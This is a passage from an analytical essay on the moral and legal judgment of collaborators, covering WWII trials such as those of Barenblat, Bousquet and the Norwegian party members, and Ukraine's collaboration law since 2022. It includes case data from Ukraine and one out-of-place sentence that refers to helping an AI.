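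Nobody disputed the events behind another charge. On 12 August 1942 the Germans assembled about 30,000 Jews on two sports grounds, supposedly to check their papers. They then split the crowd into groups to be released, sent to labour camps or sent to their deaths. Barenblat ordered his men to stop people from moving between the groups. The district court convicted him of helping to deliver persecuted people to the enemy, and thought he should have resigned beforehand.

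The Supreme Court held that Barenblat could not have delivered people who were already surrounded by German machine guns. Justice Haim Cohn thought preventing an escape could be "criminal and wicked", but the law had not made it an offence, and judges had no right to extend the law by analogy. That reasoning is sound, because a criminal court should not invent offences, but it doesn't settle whether Barenblat acted wrongly.

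Justice Moshe Landau went further. He reasoned that the Germans might have killed Barenblat if he had resigned in front of them, and that he had no legal duty to leave the Jewish police earlier because membership alone was not a crime. Landau thought it would be hypocritical for people who had never been in Barenblat's place to condemn "little men" for failing to show rare moral courage. In his view, the criminal law was written for ordinary people with ordinary weaknesses. That is a strong reason not to imprison Barenblat, and it would excuse him even if his orders were wrong.

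### Primo Levi and the refusal to judge

Primo Levi, an Italian Jewish chemist who survived Auschwitz, doubted that courts could judge prisoners who gained food, safety or a little more time to live by working for the camp. He discusses these prisoners in his essay "The Grey Zone" (1986). In a passage that Porat quotes, Levi says that a victim's guilt may be "objectively serious", but that he knows of no human tribunal that could be trusted to judge it.

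Levi objected most strongly to judging the Sonderkommandos, the Jewish prisoners whom the SS forced to work in the crematoria. When 400 Jews from Corfu refused the work, the SS killed them. Levi held that no one, not even someone who had been in the camps, was authorised to judge the men who did the work. He thought that outsiders could not know what they would have done under such pressure, and that the Nazis were responsible for much of what their victims became, because oppression corrupts the people it injures.

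It is less clear how widely Levi meant this to apply. Porat takes his statement that no one may judge to cover Jewish functionaries in general. But in *La “Zona Grigia”*, Adam Brown quotes the statement in context, where it is about the crematorium workers. Levi also declined to judge Chaim Rumkowski, the autocratic head of the Łódź ghetto's Jewish council, though he could not absolve him either. He never asked for the same restraint towards kapos as a group. In his view, they had "a quota of guilt", which grew with their freedom of choice.

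Brown replies that Levi could not follow his own advice. Levi praised the crematorium workers who revolted in October 1944 and called the others miserable. He also compared them to the corpse-carriers in an Italian novel about the plague, who rob the sick and spread the disease for profit. Brown concludes that judging such people may be inappropriate but is inevitable. This is a fair criticism of the essay, but it shows only that Levi's advice was hard to follow, not that it was bad.

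A stronger reply is that a court's refusal to judge is still a decision, because the accused goes free and the accuser gets no answer. Many survivors wanted an answer. In *Julius Siegel*, Brot (2011) studies a former functionary who faced charges from other Jews four times, first in 1946 before a court that Jewish refugees had set up in Italy.

Levi's restraint in judging seems right for prisoners who would have died if they refused and could do nothing to reduce the harm, and Israel's law largely excused such people already. It should not protect a kapo who was cruel when nobody was watching, and it is even harder to apply to governments. Levi at one point placed Quisling and the Vichy government in the same broad zone as the crematorium workers, but Brown rightly objects that any pressure on Vichy was of an entirely different kind.

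### Obedience to orders

The charter of the main Nuremberg tribunal did not allow orders as a defence, though judges could take them into account when sentencing. The judges in the Einsatzgruppen case likewise thought that an order known to be criminal could excuse someone only if they obeyed it under duress.

French officials could make a better case than the SS, because their orders came from a French government that looked lawful. Parliament voted 569 to 80 in July 1940 to give Pétain full powers, and the United States kept diplomatic relations with Vichy until November 1942. A policeman in 1941 therefore had some reason to believe he was serving the legitimate state.

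De Gaulle's provisional government maintained that Vichy had never been legitimate, but it could hardly prosecute everyone who had obeyed. Under its rules for the collaboration trials, Vichy's orders did not justify an act if the defendant could have avoided it and if, given his position, refusing would have served the nation. The defense of following orders therefore became weaker as a defendant's rank rose. This is reasonable, because a prefect's refusal could disrupt an operation, while a village gendarme's might achieve very little. Senior officials had also often helped to write the orders.

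René Bousquet became head of Vichy's police in April 1942, and that summer he agreed with the SS that French police would arrest foreign Jews. On 16 and 17 July they arrested about 13,000 people in and around Paris, including some 4,000 children. In August they rounded up thousands more in the southern zone, where no German troops were yet present to force them.

In 1949 the High Court acquitted Bousquet of the most serious charge but sentenced him to five years of national degradation for having served in the Vichy government. It lifted the penalty at once because he had helped the resistance. *Redemption for wrongdoing* (Elster 2006) treats this kind of plea separately. Bousquet was charged with crimes against humanity in 1991, but a gunman killed him in 1993 before he could stand trial.

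The verdict of 1949 is very hard to defend. The court paid little attention to the deportations, and Bousquet could not plausibly claim to have been a mere instrument of the state, because he had negotiated the arrests with the Germans. The policemen who made the arrests had a better claim to leniency, but they had some freedom too. In Nancy, police officers warned the Jews they were supposed to arrest in July 1942, and most of those Jews escaped. Warnings from policemen also helped to keep the number of arrests in Paris far below the German target. An officer might sincerely have believed that he owed obedience to Vichy, but he could hardly have thought that arresting small children was ordinary police work.

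### Pétain and the lesser evil

At his trial in the summer of 1945, Marshal Pétain, aged 89, told the High Court that he had used his power as a shield to protect the French people. He did not say that he had merely obeyed. The court sentenced him to death, and de Gaulle changed the sentence to life imprisonment. But according to White, in *France Under Occupation*, for about 25 years after the liberation the French remembered de Gaulle as the sword that freed the country and Pétain as the shield that had protected it.

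The Dutch government had drawn up a useful test for such claims in 1937, when it secretly instructed officials to stay at their posts during an invasion for the sake of the population, but to leave once their work helped the enemy more than the people. Applying this test to a particular official means asking whether he averted any harm, whether his staying made the occupier more effective, and whether he should have resigned at some point.

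Historians have mostly rejected Pétain's claim to have averted harm. The most influential was Robert Paxton, whose *Vichy France* (1972) drew heavily on captured German records. He found that Vichy repeatedly sought a closer partnership than Berlin wanted. He also compared France with western countries that had no government like Vichy, and found little sign that the French were better fed or less exploited.

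National survival rates are weak evidence of what a government did. Pétain's defenders can point out that about three-quarters of the Jews in France survived. *Jodenvervolging en daderprocessen in België en Nederland (1944-1951)* (Wouters and Zurné, 2016) reports that the Germans deported about 40 per cent of the Jews in Belgium and 75 per cent of those in the Netherlands, and cites research that explains the gap between those two countries mainly by the Germans' own priorities. In France, it also helped that the country was large, many people were willing to hide Jews, and Italy protected Jews in its occupation zone until September 1943.

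A few historians, notably Alain Michel, have argued that Vichy gave up foreign Jews to protect French ones. Jews with French citizenship did survive at a higher rate. But Vichy passed its own anti-Jewish statute in October 1940 without a German order, and about a third of the roughly 76,000 Jews deported from France were French citizens. Even if Michel is right about the policy, Vichy was protecting some Jews by helping to arrest others.

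Pétain also does badly on the other two questions. The Germans had too few police in France to carry out the arrests alone, and his reputation made it easier for others to collaborate. He had an obvious chance to leave in November 1942, when Germany occupied the southern zone and Vichy lost most of the independence it was supposed to protect. Some of his advisers urged him to fly to North Africa, but he stayed.

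### What it means to avert something worse

Israeli law required a defendant to have actually averted a greater harm, which seems right for a justification. Someone who reasonably tried and failed has a good excuse instead, and the law allowed a court to reduce his sentence. In practice, however, no one could know what would have happened if the defendant had acted differently.

In the Barenblat case, Cohn thought that even if the charge of delivering people to the Germans had been valid, Barenblat could have relied on the lesser-evil defence, because keeping order might have stopped the guards from firing into the crowd. Barenblat had never clearly said that he intended this, but Cohn inferred it from the presence of the machine guns. He held that once there was some evidence for the defence, the prosecution had to disprove it. He also held that a person could choose a risk of later death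 for many over the immediate death of a few.

This part of the judgment is much less convincing. Armed guards stood over most deportations, so the same argument would justify helping with nearly all of them. Later events give the court's reasoning some support, since about 5,000 people, almost half of those chosen for death, were saved. Some left through a hole in the fence with the help of the Jewish police. But Barenblat could not have counted on that when he gave his orders.

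The district court had held that the law never allowed anyone to sacrifice some Jews to save others. Justice Yitzhak Olshan, the Supreme Court's president, disagreed. He imagined the Germans threatening to hang hundreds of hostages unless the ghetto handed over a resistance fighter, and the Jewish police doing so. Olshan thought the law's wording would protect the police, however repugnant the act. He left it to historians to decide whether the Jewish councils had been right to cooperate, but acknowledged that their existence had helped the Nazis by giving them somewhere to send orders.

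### Galopin and the wartime mayors

Belgian industrialists made a more limited claim than Pétain. Alexandre Galopin headed the Société Générale, a holding company that controlled much of Belgian industry. As the government fled in May 1940, ministers asked him and two other bankers to look after the country's economic interests. Under the Galopin policy, factories could reopen and sell goods to Germany to pay for imported food, but not make weapons or seek unusual profits. Galopin also hoped to stop the Germans from dismantling the factories and deporting the workers, as they had in the First World War.

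The policy achieved only part of this. It kept factories intact and many people in work, but Germany sent far less food than Belgium needed, and by the liberation it owed Belgium tens of billions of francs for goods. In October 1942 Germany began conscripting Belgians for work there anyway. The ban on weapons also had only a limited effect, because a war economy needs coal and steel as much as guns.

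October 1942 would therefore have been a sensible time to reconsider. A complete shutdown would have left Belgians without coal or wages, so the industrialists had a real dilemma, but they could have cut production further than they did. No court tested Galopin's defence, because Flemish collaborationists murdered him in February 1944. The 1945 decree that narrowed the offence of economic collaboration incorporated much of his reasoning.

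Mayors said that if they resigned, the Germans would appoint a Nazi, and this was often true. The Dutch still say "like a mayor in wartime" of someone who stays in a bad position to prevent something worse, and Flemings long pictured the collaborating mayor as a man who sacrificed himself to keep his town fed. Wouters and Zurné trace both images to the administrative and judicial proceedings after the war. Mayors in those proceedings had their own conduct to defend, which is a reason to treat both images with caution.

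A replacement might have been more zealous, but he would also have had less authority over the town's officials and police. Mayors could also refuse an order without resigning. In June 1942 the mayors of the Brussels district refused to hand out the yellow stars that Jews had to wear, so the Germans had to do it themselves. Antwerp's city administration distributed the stars, and that August the local police helped round up Jews. Leo Delwaide, Antwerp's mayor, stayed in office until early 1944, and no court convicted him after the war. The Brussels case suggests that a mayor could keep the food supply running and still refuse to take part in persecution, and that one who obeyed every order to avoid being replaced gave up the main benefit of staying.

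### Ignorance

An unwitting helper of an AI would most need to plead ignorance. Postwar courts found this plea difficult to judge because defendants often knew part of the truth. Someone may know what his work serves, suspect it, or avoid finding out. People who avoid finding out usually suspect something already, but a person can also suspect something and have no safe way to check.

The clearest case is the trial of Bruno Tesch, whose Hamburg firm supplied Zyklon B, a pesticide and poison gas, to Auschwitz and other camps. In March 1946 he told a British military court that he had thought the camps used it only against lice. The prosecution had to prove that he knew the gas was being used to kill people. A former bookkeeper testified to having seen a report in which Tesch described advising the authorities on how to gas Jews. The court sentenced Tesch and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, to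 death, but acquitted Joachim Drosihn, a technician who had no control over the sales.

The test was a good one because Zyklon B had an innocent use, so selling it did not by itself prove guilt. The court gave no written reasons, so it is unclear whether the judges thought Weinbacher had read the report or only that he must have known. Drosihn's acquittal suggests that knowledge was not enough to convict someone who could do nothing to stop the supply.

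The district court thought Barenblat had known beforehand what the selection was for. He had helped keep order at a similar assembly in nearby Olkusz and later learned that the Germans had sent some of the town's Jews to their deaths. He testified that he had feared the same would happen in Będzin. Landau called this a bad feeling rather than actual knowledge. The Germans had deliberately encouraged the confusion by assembling the Jews of another town and sending them all home. Even members of the Jewish council seem to have believed the story that papers would be checked.

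Landau's distinction is fair to Barenblat, who could not have demanded the truth from the SS, but it would be too generous to an official who could have asked questions, delayed or transferred to another job at little risk. If that official strongly suspected that his work was helping to kill people, he should have found out or stopped. How much he should have done depends on what he would have risked or lost by doing it.

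Maurice Papon, the Bordeaux official who said he had stayed in office to help the resistance, had more choice than Barenblat. In 1998 a jury convicted him of complicity in arresting and detaining Jews but acquitted him of complicity in their murder, and the court sentenced him to ten years. Many people took the split verdict to mean that the jurors were unsure whether he knew the deportees would be killed. If so, the verdict was defensible, because an official who did not know about the gas chambers still knew that he was helping to send children and old people away under guard. Nobody could have believed that Germany wanted them all as workers, so Papon had every reason to ask where the trains were taking them.

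## What the trials got wrong, and how Ukraine has met the same problems

Oliver Langeland, who had led the military resistance group Milorg in Oslo, became one of the best-known critics of Norway's treason trials. He published *Dømmer ikke* (*Judge Not*) in 1948, which sold around 25,000 copies, and a second book in 1949. He attacked the government's conduct before, during and after the war, and questioned whether the courts were punishing the right people. Some readers thought he had turned against his country, but his resistance record made it hard to dismiss him as a bitter Nazi.

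By then academics, churchmen, businessmen and politicians were also complaining. They objected to the trials' legal basis and enormous scope, and many thought Norway should have tried only its most important collaborators. The trials' neglect of crimes against Jews, which now looks like their worst fault, became a prominent criticism only decades later.

### Law made in exile or after the war

Norway's constitution forbids retroactive laws, yet the Treason Decree of December 1944 covered membership in Quisling's party, NS, going back to April 1940. The first decree against membership dated only from January 1942, so someone who joined in October 1940 had broken no law that mentioned membership.

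The Supreme Court ruled that membership was already treason under the old criminal code. This gave the authorities an answer to the objection that the later decree was retroactive, because the decree could then only help defendants by allowing milder penalties. The logic is sound, but it depends on a disputed reading of the code that no court had announced when most members joined. The ruling also does not justify new burdens, such as the members' joint liability for damage.

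Many members may not have heard of the decrees either. The government issued them in London, and in 1941 the Germans had confiscated most Norwegians' radios. Party members could keep theirs, but listening to London was a crime. A man who joined after the Germans had banned every other party surely knew that his neighbours would think it a betrayal, but he had much less warning that he could lose his vote and part of his savings for it.

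Denmark's law was more openly retroactive. Parliament passed it in June 1945, applied it to acts committed since the German invasion of 9 April 1940, and brought back the death penalty, which the criminal code of 1930 had abolished. The law was especially hard on some early volunteers for the Eastern Front. Denmark's government had stayed in office until August 1943, and in 1941 it had allowed army officers to join the Danish corps that fought the Soviet Union. Courts later sent volunteers from this corps to prison. An officer might have suspected that his government was acting under German pressure, but he could hardly have known that he was committing a crime.

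Retroactivity is a weaker objection when the conduct was plainly wrong at the time. People who beat prisoners in 1944, for example, had fair warning that they were doing wrong. The objection is much stronger when the state had permitted the conduct, or when people were punished for joining a party that was legal when they joined.

### Guilt by membership

Norwegian prosecutors did not have to prove what a party member had intended, so a committed Nazi and a man who had joined to keep his job were guilty of the same offence. A judge could still give them different sentences.

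The main Nuremberg tribunal set a higher standard when it declared the SS a criminal organisation in 1946. It exempted men the state had drafted without giving them a choice, and men who had not known of the SS's crimes, provided they had committed none themselves.

Guilt by membership also distorted how Norwegians saw the occupation. Newspapers followed the early trials of party members closely. Andenæs, who had helped plan the trials, later thought it dangerous that the public identified this one group with everything the country had suffered. Norwegians whose conduct had been ambiguous could then count themselves among the resisters, and some called loudly for harsh punishment.

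### More cases than the courts could handle

Norwegian ministers in London expected to finish the trials within a year of the liberation. The authorities investigated almost twice as many cases as they had anticipated, and the trials lasted until 1957. In *Adjudication*, Seemann (2024) describes how the workload of 1946 and 1947 coincided with growing complaints that the trials were too harsh, so the original agreement in favour of them began to break down.

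Delay was itself a punishment, even for suspects whose investigations ended without a penalty. They could wait years for a decision, unable to return to their old jobs and already guilty in their neighbours' eyes. Prosecutors' written penalties helped reduce the backlog, but people who accepted them never had a trial.

Belgium had more than four times as many files as Norway and prosecuted only about one in seven. Probably no legal system of that size could have examined so many carefully. Both countries had defined collaboration so broadly that someone had to narrow the definition later, and in practice prosecutors did much of that.

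### Sentences that depended on the date

Norwegian judges became more lenient towards volunteers for the Eastern Front as the trials went on. Denmark's parliament made a similar change by law in June 1946, when it cut the normal minimum sentence for enlisting in the German forces from four years to two.

The economic cases came to trial late, so businessmen benefited more than ordinary party members as the public mood softened. If chance had decided the order of the trials, this would have been unfair only to individuals, not to ordinary party members as a group. Quisling did not benefit, because Norway tried and executed him within six months of the liberation.

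Some leniency was reasonable, because anger had probably made the early sentences too harsh. A government could also even out the differences afterwards by pardoning people sentenced early, but it could not help those it had already executed.

### The crimes that hardly counted

Treason is a crime against a state, so the courts focused on what defendants had done to Norway and gave much less attention to what they had done to people most Norwegians did not see as part of the national struggle.

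The clearest example is Knut Rød, a police inspector who organised the arrest of Jews in Oslo on 26 November 1942. A German ship took 532 people away that day, and nearly all of them died, most at Auschwitz. Courts acquitted Rød in 1946 and again in 1948, accepting that he had secretly helped the resistance and that taking part in the arrests had allowed him to keep doing so. He returned to the police. Even if Rød did help the resistance, the courts treated protecting other Norwegians as a justification for helping to deport Jewish families.

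Several thousand Norwegians volunteered for the Waffen-SS, and some served in divisions that murdered civilians and prisoners of war. Courts tried the volunteers mainly for fighting for the enemy, not for what they had done in the east. Other Norwegians guarded camps where thousands of Soviet and Yugoslav prisoners died. Courts convicted some of the guards, but the camps were only a marginal part of the trials as a whole.

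Belgium's failure to convict Antwerp's wartime mayor suggests a similar neglect there. This neglect was worse than the other faults because it undermined the ranking of guilt. Norwegian courts punished people for paying a party subscription but, in the same years, cleared a man who had organised a deportation.

### The authorities' defence and the Langeland affair

The Norwegian authorities had a serious defence of the trials. Resistance leaders had warned London during the war that people hated collaborators intensely, and officials believed that only swift and fairly strict trials would prevent mob violence. Seemann (2024), in *Interpretation*, notes that officials thought the trials had succeeded because they secured peace and stability in the first months after the liberation. Norway did avoid the thousands of killings that France experienced. But the risk of mob violence was a much better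 reason to arrest suspected torturers in 1945 than to fine passive party members in 1947, when they were in little danger of being lynched.

The authorities also argued that changing the rules midway would violate equal treatment. If parliament had narrowed the offences in 1946, a man whose case came up late would have escaped a penalty that others had already served for the same conduct. Officials had promised to follow the rule of law, so they were reluctant to make broad changes or grant amnesties.

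This was a reasonable concern, but the authorities could not keep treatment equal anyway, because judges became more lenient under the same law. It would probably have been fairer to narrow the law openly and cancel the corresponding penalties already imposed. That would have been expensive, and embarrassing for a government that wanted to restore faith in the courts.

The government was very sensitive to such criticism by the time Langeland's books appeared. In December 1948 it appointed a special advocate, Øystein Thommessen, to investigate Langeland's "campaign against the treason trials". Thommessen's report answered each of Langeland's claims and came out in 1950. That November Langeland went on trial in Oslo, officially for libelling senior officials in passages of his books. The court summoned 125 witnesses for a hearing planned to last three weeks, and spectators filled the gallery.

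Prosecuting Langeland, a prominent critic, was a poor way to show that the earlier prosecutions had been fair, even though officials were entitled to answer false accusations and some of his may have been false. The Cold War gave the government another reason to be firm, because it wanted to show how it would deal with future disloyalty. The dispute continued anyway, and Parliament debated Thommessen's report in 1952. Another official commission reported on the trials ten years later.

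### Ukraine's law of March 2022

Norway's ministers wrote their decrees in exile, with limited knowledge of conditions at home, whereas Ukraine's parliament could legislate in Kyiv while most of the country was still free. On 3 March 2022, a week after Russia's full-scale invasion began, it added Article 111-1, on "collaborative activity", to the Criminal Code.

*Four years of "prevention"* (2026), by Deputat, Syniuk and Demura of the Ukrainian human rights organisation ZMINA, explains that parliament passed Ukraine's collaboration law mainly to deter citizens from working with Russia in places it had occupied or might soon occupy. They criticise the law for taking too little account of people in Crimea and parts of the east, who had already lived under occupation for eight years.

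The article applies only to Ukrainian citizens and has eight grades, called parts. Every part carries a ban of 10 to 15 years on holding certain posts or doing certain kinds of work. The last column shows how many proceedings the Security Service investigated between March 2022 and December 2025, according to Deputat and colleagues.

| Part | Conduct | Main penalty | Proceedings |
|---|---|---|---|
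| 1 | Publicly denying Russia's aggression or calling for support for Russia | The ban alone | 450 |
| 2 | Voluntarily taking a non-managerial post in the occupation authorities | The ban, with or without confiscation of property | 287 |
| 3 | Spreading propaganda in schools or introducing Russian education standards | Corrective labour, short-term arrest or up to 3 years in prison | 601 |
| 4 | Giving resources to Russian-controlled forces or doing business with the occupier | A fine or 3 to 5 years in prison | 913 |
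| 5 | Voluntarily taking a managerial post in the occupation authorities, or helping to organise illegal elections | 5 to 10 years in prison | 3,956 |
| 6 | Organising political events or information work with the occupier | 10 to 12 years in prison | 391 |
| 7 | Voluntarily joining the occupier's courts, police or armed forces, or helping those forces fight Ukraine | 12 to 15 years in prison | 2,174 |
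| 8 | Causing death or other grave harm through conduct in Parts 5 to 7 | 15 years or life in prison | 8 |

This scale is more detailed than Norway's, and in some ways better. Someone who only speaks in favour of Russia cannot go to prison under Part 1. Police work for the occupier ranks near the top, as it did in Denmark after the war.

However, the scale mostly grades people by the post they held, not by what they did in it. Part 2 covers jobs without management duties and carries a ban, while Part 5 covers management jobs and carries at least five years in prison. In one case from 2025, prosecutors first suspected the technical manager of a timber-processing unit in Kupiansk under Part 5, and a court detained him. They later changed the charge to Part 2, and the court released him on a personal undertaking. He no longer faced a prison sentence.

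The boundaries with other offences are also unclear. In ZMINA's *A study on four years of practice in holding individuals accountable*, Onysiia Syniuk compares cases against forestry managers. Courts convicted some under Part 5 and others under Part 7, which is meant for people in law enforcement, and did not explain the difference.

Taking a post in the occupation authorities can even count as treason, which carries 15 years or life in prison under martial law. Sud.ua's *The Supreme Court Shapes Practice During the War* reports a ruling that applied the treason article to switching sides and voluntarily taking such posts. Global Rights Compliance's *Judicial practice on collaboration cases*, a database covering 2022 to 2025, lists 1,880 treason judgments.

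### How many cases there are

*Survival or crime* (Syniuk, Deputat and colleagues, 2024) reported 9,179 collaboration proceedings by 15 June 2024, citing the Security Service. The service's newer total, in the table, is lower, at 8,780, although it runs to the end of 2025. The two counts evidently cover different things, so the lower figure does not show a decline. The police also handle some cases, and the State Bureau of Investigation reported another 757 collaboration proceedings in January 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *1,600 people suspected of crimes against national security* (2026).

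The prosecutors' annual figures are better evidence that new cases have declined. Prosecutors recorded 3,207 offences under the article in 2023, 2,420 in 2024 and 1,714 in 2025. Cases under the two mildest parts fell fastest, from 709 to 64, which suggests that investigators had begun to focus on more serious conduct. Another likely reason for the decline is that Ukraine liberated most of the recovered territory in 2022, so investigators had already dealt with many of the people they could reach.

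By the end of 2025 the public court register contained 3,103 judgments under the article. Only 11 were acquittals, seven of them in 2025. This conviction rate does not prove that courts convicted innocent people, because prosecutors may have dropped weak cases and many defendants agreed to plead guilty. But between 2023 and 2025 prosecutors closed no investigations on the ground that the suspect was innocent or the evidence was insufficient.

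In 2025 more than 80 per cent of judgments under Parts 3, 5 and 7 concerned people tried in their absence, usually because they were in Russia or in territory it held. Those who did appear had often spent a long time in custody. In 47 of 56 Part 5 cases with the defendant present, the defendant was held without bail, and detention averaged a year and five months. One woman near Kyiv, accused of giving Russian soldiers lodging and other help, spent more than two years and nine months in custody before an appeal court found that she had already served her sentence.

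### Teachers, medics and municipal workers

Human Rights Watch's *All She Did Was Help People*, based on research up to September 2024, takes its title from what a defence lawyer said about a client in Lyman, eastern Ukraine. The client was a 53-year-old railway station cleaner who had been a community leader before the invasion. When the head of her district fled, she took over, dealt with the occupation authorities for residents and helped them get food and coal. Because she had a bicycle, she could deliver aid to people who couldn't travel. A court found that she had held an administrative post and sentenced her to five years in prison, and an appeal court upheld the verdict.

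An electrician from the same city ran its electricity service under the occupation and led work to restore power before winter. He received three years in prison, which an appeal court replaced with probation. A veterinarian in the Luhansk region received ten years, in her absence, for becoming deputy head of veterinary medicine at a municipal clinic. Human Rights Watch found no sign in these three case files that the defendants had intended or caused harm.

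A 43-year-old teacher of Ukrainian agreed in August 2022 to become director of a school in her city. Her family says she needed the income to support her mother, ill brother and ten-year-old son. She held the post for just over a month, while the school was closed. After the liberation she passed a security screening, but several months later prosecutors charged her with introducing Russian education standards. She received a year in prison, and an appeal court added six months, partly because of the "extremely negative consequences" of her actions for Ukrainian education. It is hard to see what those consequences were if the school was closed throughout.

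Medical staff have generally faced charges for managing institutions rather than for treating patients. A court sentenced a doctor from Melitopol in absentia to six years for becoming a hospital's medical director. Deputat and colleagues report that courts in 2025 also convicted people who had worked in fire and rescue units.

The sentences are inconsistent as well. A man who guarded a market and a pharmacy in return for food received four years in prison under Part 4. Two others convicted under the same part were only fined: an agricultural businessman who sold crops to Russia and paid taxes to the occupation authorities, and a boiler technician who gave Russian soldiers water and cigarettes so they would let him through a checkpoint on his way to work. The Prosecutor General's Office of Ukraine has reported that a former policeman who gave the Russians his service pistol and urged his colleagues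 to surrender their weapons was also convicted under Part 4, though his offence seems more serious than the technician's.

Coercion should be a defence, because the article requires several of the acts to be voluntary, but courts have often demanded proof that few defendants could provide. The guard said that Russian soldiers had threatened his family, but the court found no "objective data" to support him. The head of a workshop near Kharkiv said that soldiers had beaten him and threatened his parents until he handed over three vehicles. Two people close to him supported his account, but the court still sentenced him to five years. Human Rights Watch could not verify such claims, and some may be false, but it found only one acquittal based on coercion.

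Courts have also inferred from defendants' failure to leave occupied territory that they acted voluntarily. The inference is weak because leaving could be dangerous and people had relatives to look after. It also leads courts to punish some of the people their neighbours most needed.

### The government's reasons and the law of occupation

Ukraine has strong reasons to prosecute collaborators during the war. Russia needs local people to run the areas it occupies, and some of them help it find veterans and activists. In *Collaborationism has consequences*, the Prosecutor General's Office describes its targets as people who "consciously chose" to work for the occupier. In a September 2022 letter, the education ministry called any managerial, teaching or research post under the occupation "categorically unacceptable".

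Other officials have taken different positions on whom to prosecute. Dmytro Lubinets, parliament's human rights commissioner, said that Ukraine would not prosecute people for taking Russian benefits or applying for a Russian passport, but suggested that it should prosecute anyone who worked for the occupation authorities. The chair of parliament's law enforcement committee accepted that some people had to cooperate for humanitarian reasons and said he wanted to soften the law.

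The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949 provides for some cooperation with an occupier. Article 51 lets an occupier require adults to work in public utilities, or to help feed, shelter, clothe, transport and care for the population. The occupier may not make them serve in its armed forces or take part in military operations. Article 56 requires it to keep hospitals and public health services running with the cooperation of local authorities, and to let all medical staff do their jobs. Article 50 imposes a similar duty for institutions that care for and educate children.

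Human Rights Watch concludes that Ukraine should not punish its citizens for such work. The Convention does not state this, because its rules are addressed to the occupier, but the conclusion is persuasive because it makes little sense to expect local officials to help keep a hospital open and then let their own government imprison them for it. An adviser to two Ukrainian ministries told Human Rights Watch that anyone who voluntarily ran an institution, by hiring staff and signing orders, was definitely a collaborator. A human rights lawyer argued more convincingly that doctors can treat patients in a hospital only if somebody runs it.

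Teachers are harder to judge. A maths teacher does nothing for Russia's war by teaching fractions, and removing her would leave her pupils with no lessons or with a teacher from Russia. A history teacher who tells the same pupils that Ukraine is not a real country is helping the occupier, even if she needs the salary. Part 3 ought to distinguish between them, but "implementing education standards" could describe both teachers' work.

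### Attempts to change the law

Prosecutors have moved further than parliament. In May 2024 the Prosecutor General's Office told regional prosecutors to follow international humanitarian law in collaboration cases and to distinguish criminal collaboration from necessary dealings with the occupier. New investigations fell over the summer, and UN human rights monitors linked the drop to the instruction.

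In July 2024 parliament had 16 relevant bills before it, most of which would have made the law harsher. Syniuk and colleagues recommended instead that the state bar minor offenders from office without a criminal trial and consider an amnesty law. Parliament had still not amended Article 111-1 by April 2026, when Deputat and colleagues published their study. They blame a lack of agreement about what to change and a reluctance to change anything before the active fighting ends. In February 2026 members were discussing another restriction, which would make election candidates disclose any cooperation with the occupiers (Литвин, 2026, *В Україні планують заблокувати зрадникам «шлях до влади»*).

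The courts have not corrected the law either. Deputat and colleagues found that the Supreme Court largely confirmed its earlier positions in 2025. Syniuk says that courts, including the Supreme Court, generally infer intent from the fact that someone held a post. In March 2026 a UN commission of inquiry concluded that the broad definition of collaboration had caused legal uncertainty, and that acts that did not harm national security were being treated as crimes.

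### Which faults Ukraine avoided and which it repeated

Ukraine clearly did better than Norway and Denmark on retroactivity. The new article took effect in mid-March 2022, so citizens could in principle read it before deciding whether to accept a post. But publishing a law early gives little warning if a school cook and a lawyer are equally unsure what it means. Many citizens could not tell what the article prohibited, and ZMINA received thousands of calls from people asking whether something they were doing had become a crime.

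Norway made membership of Nasjonal Samling (NS) a crime in itself. Ukraine avoided making party membership a crime, but it has repeated much of the injustice by treating acceptance of a post under occupation as proof of intent. In one respect this is worse than the Norwegian rule, because an electrician who accepts a post may keep his neighbours' homes warm, while a passive NS member did nothing useful for his neighbours by paying his subscription.

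Ukraine's caseload is still far smaller than Norway's relative to population, but this may not last. A lawyer interviewed by Human Rights Watch estimated that Crimea alone has 30,000 to 40,000 teachers. If Ukraine regained the peninsula and applied Part 3 to all of them, it would face several times as many cases as it has opened under the whole article since 2022. Norway's experience suggests that Ukraine would have to abandon most of the cases, rush them or leave people waiting for years.

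It is too early to say whether sentences will soften as they did after 1945, but being charged has already become less likely. Someone who praised Russia online in 2023 was much more likely to face a case under Part 1 than someone who did the same in 2025. Prosecutors made this change without any amendment to the law, so people convicted earlier have not benefited.

The comparison is least certain for the worst crimes. The Security Service has investigated only eight cases under Part 8, which covers conduct that causes death or other grave harm, but prosecutors can also use the articles on treason and war crimes. By November 2024 prosecutors had registered more than 147,000 alleged war crimes and other abuses, so Ukraine is not ignoring violence against civilians the way Norway largely ignored violence against Jews. A search for collaborators can still get in the way of helping victims. Human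 Rights Watch interviewed a woman who said that Russian soldiers had repeatedly raped her, and that she had submitted on condition that they leave her 13-year-old daughter alone. After the liberation, officials searched her house, gave her a lie-detector test and accused her of collaborating. The authorities did not recognise her as a survivor of sexual violence until late that summer.

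## How collaborators earned leniency and returned to society

Some defendants in the postwar trials had served the occupier and later worked against him. In many French and Norwegian cases, this resistance earned them a lighter penalty or none. Elster calls their plea an argument from redemption, in which the defendant admits that he did wrong as an agent of the regime but asks the court to also consider what he did afterwards.

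### Why later resistance could count

A collaborator who pleads redemption may accept all the blame for what he did in 1942 and still think that what he did in 1944 should affect his sentence. His plea is neither an excuse nor a justification, unlike a plea of duress, which claims that he deserves less blame for the original act. Elster believes the role of redemption sets such trials apart from ordinary criminal justice. The difference seems to be one of degree, since a burglar who testifies against his gang may also get a shorter sentence, though few people would say that his testimony made up for the burglary.

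French law allowed a court to lift national degradation from someone who had later fought the Germans or taken an active, effective and sustained part in the Resistance. The High Court lifted it for René Bousquet, the police chief who had agreed with the SS that French police would arrest foreign Jews.

The plea of having later helped the Resistance makes most sense when the charge is treason. If a man's offence was helping his country's enemy, helping his country against that enemy, at some risk to himself, seems to undo part of the offence. It is also evidence that he is no longer dangerous. The plea is much weaker when he harmed particular people. A policeman who arrested a family in 1942 did nothing for that family by carrying messages for the Resistance in 1944.

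Elster sets two limits on pleading later resistance. The plea loses moral force, and sometimes legal force, if the defendant joined the resistance to redeem himself. It may also fail if his earlier acts were too grave for anything to wipe out, and Bousquet's plea should have failed for this reason. Knut Rød, the Oslo police inspector, claimed to have been helping the resistance all along, so his plea was closer to a lesser-evil defence.

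### The trouble with rewarding late converts

The prospect of leniency for collaborators who change sides can weaken an occupier. If a clerk in a collaborationist ministry in 1943 expects the same sentence whatever he does next, he has little reason to stop and some reason to hope that Germany wins. If he expects credit for changing sides, he may start leaking documents.

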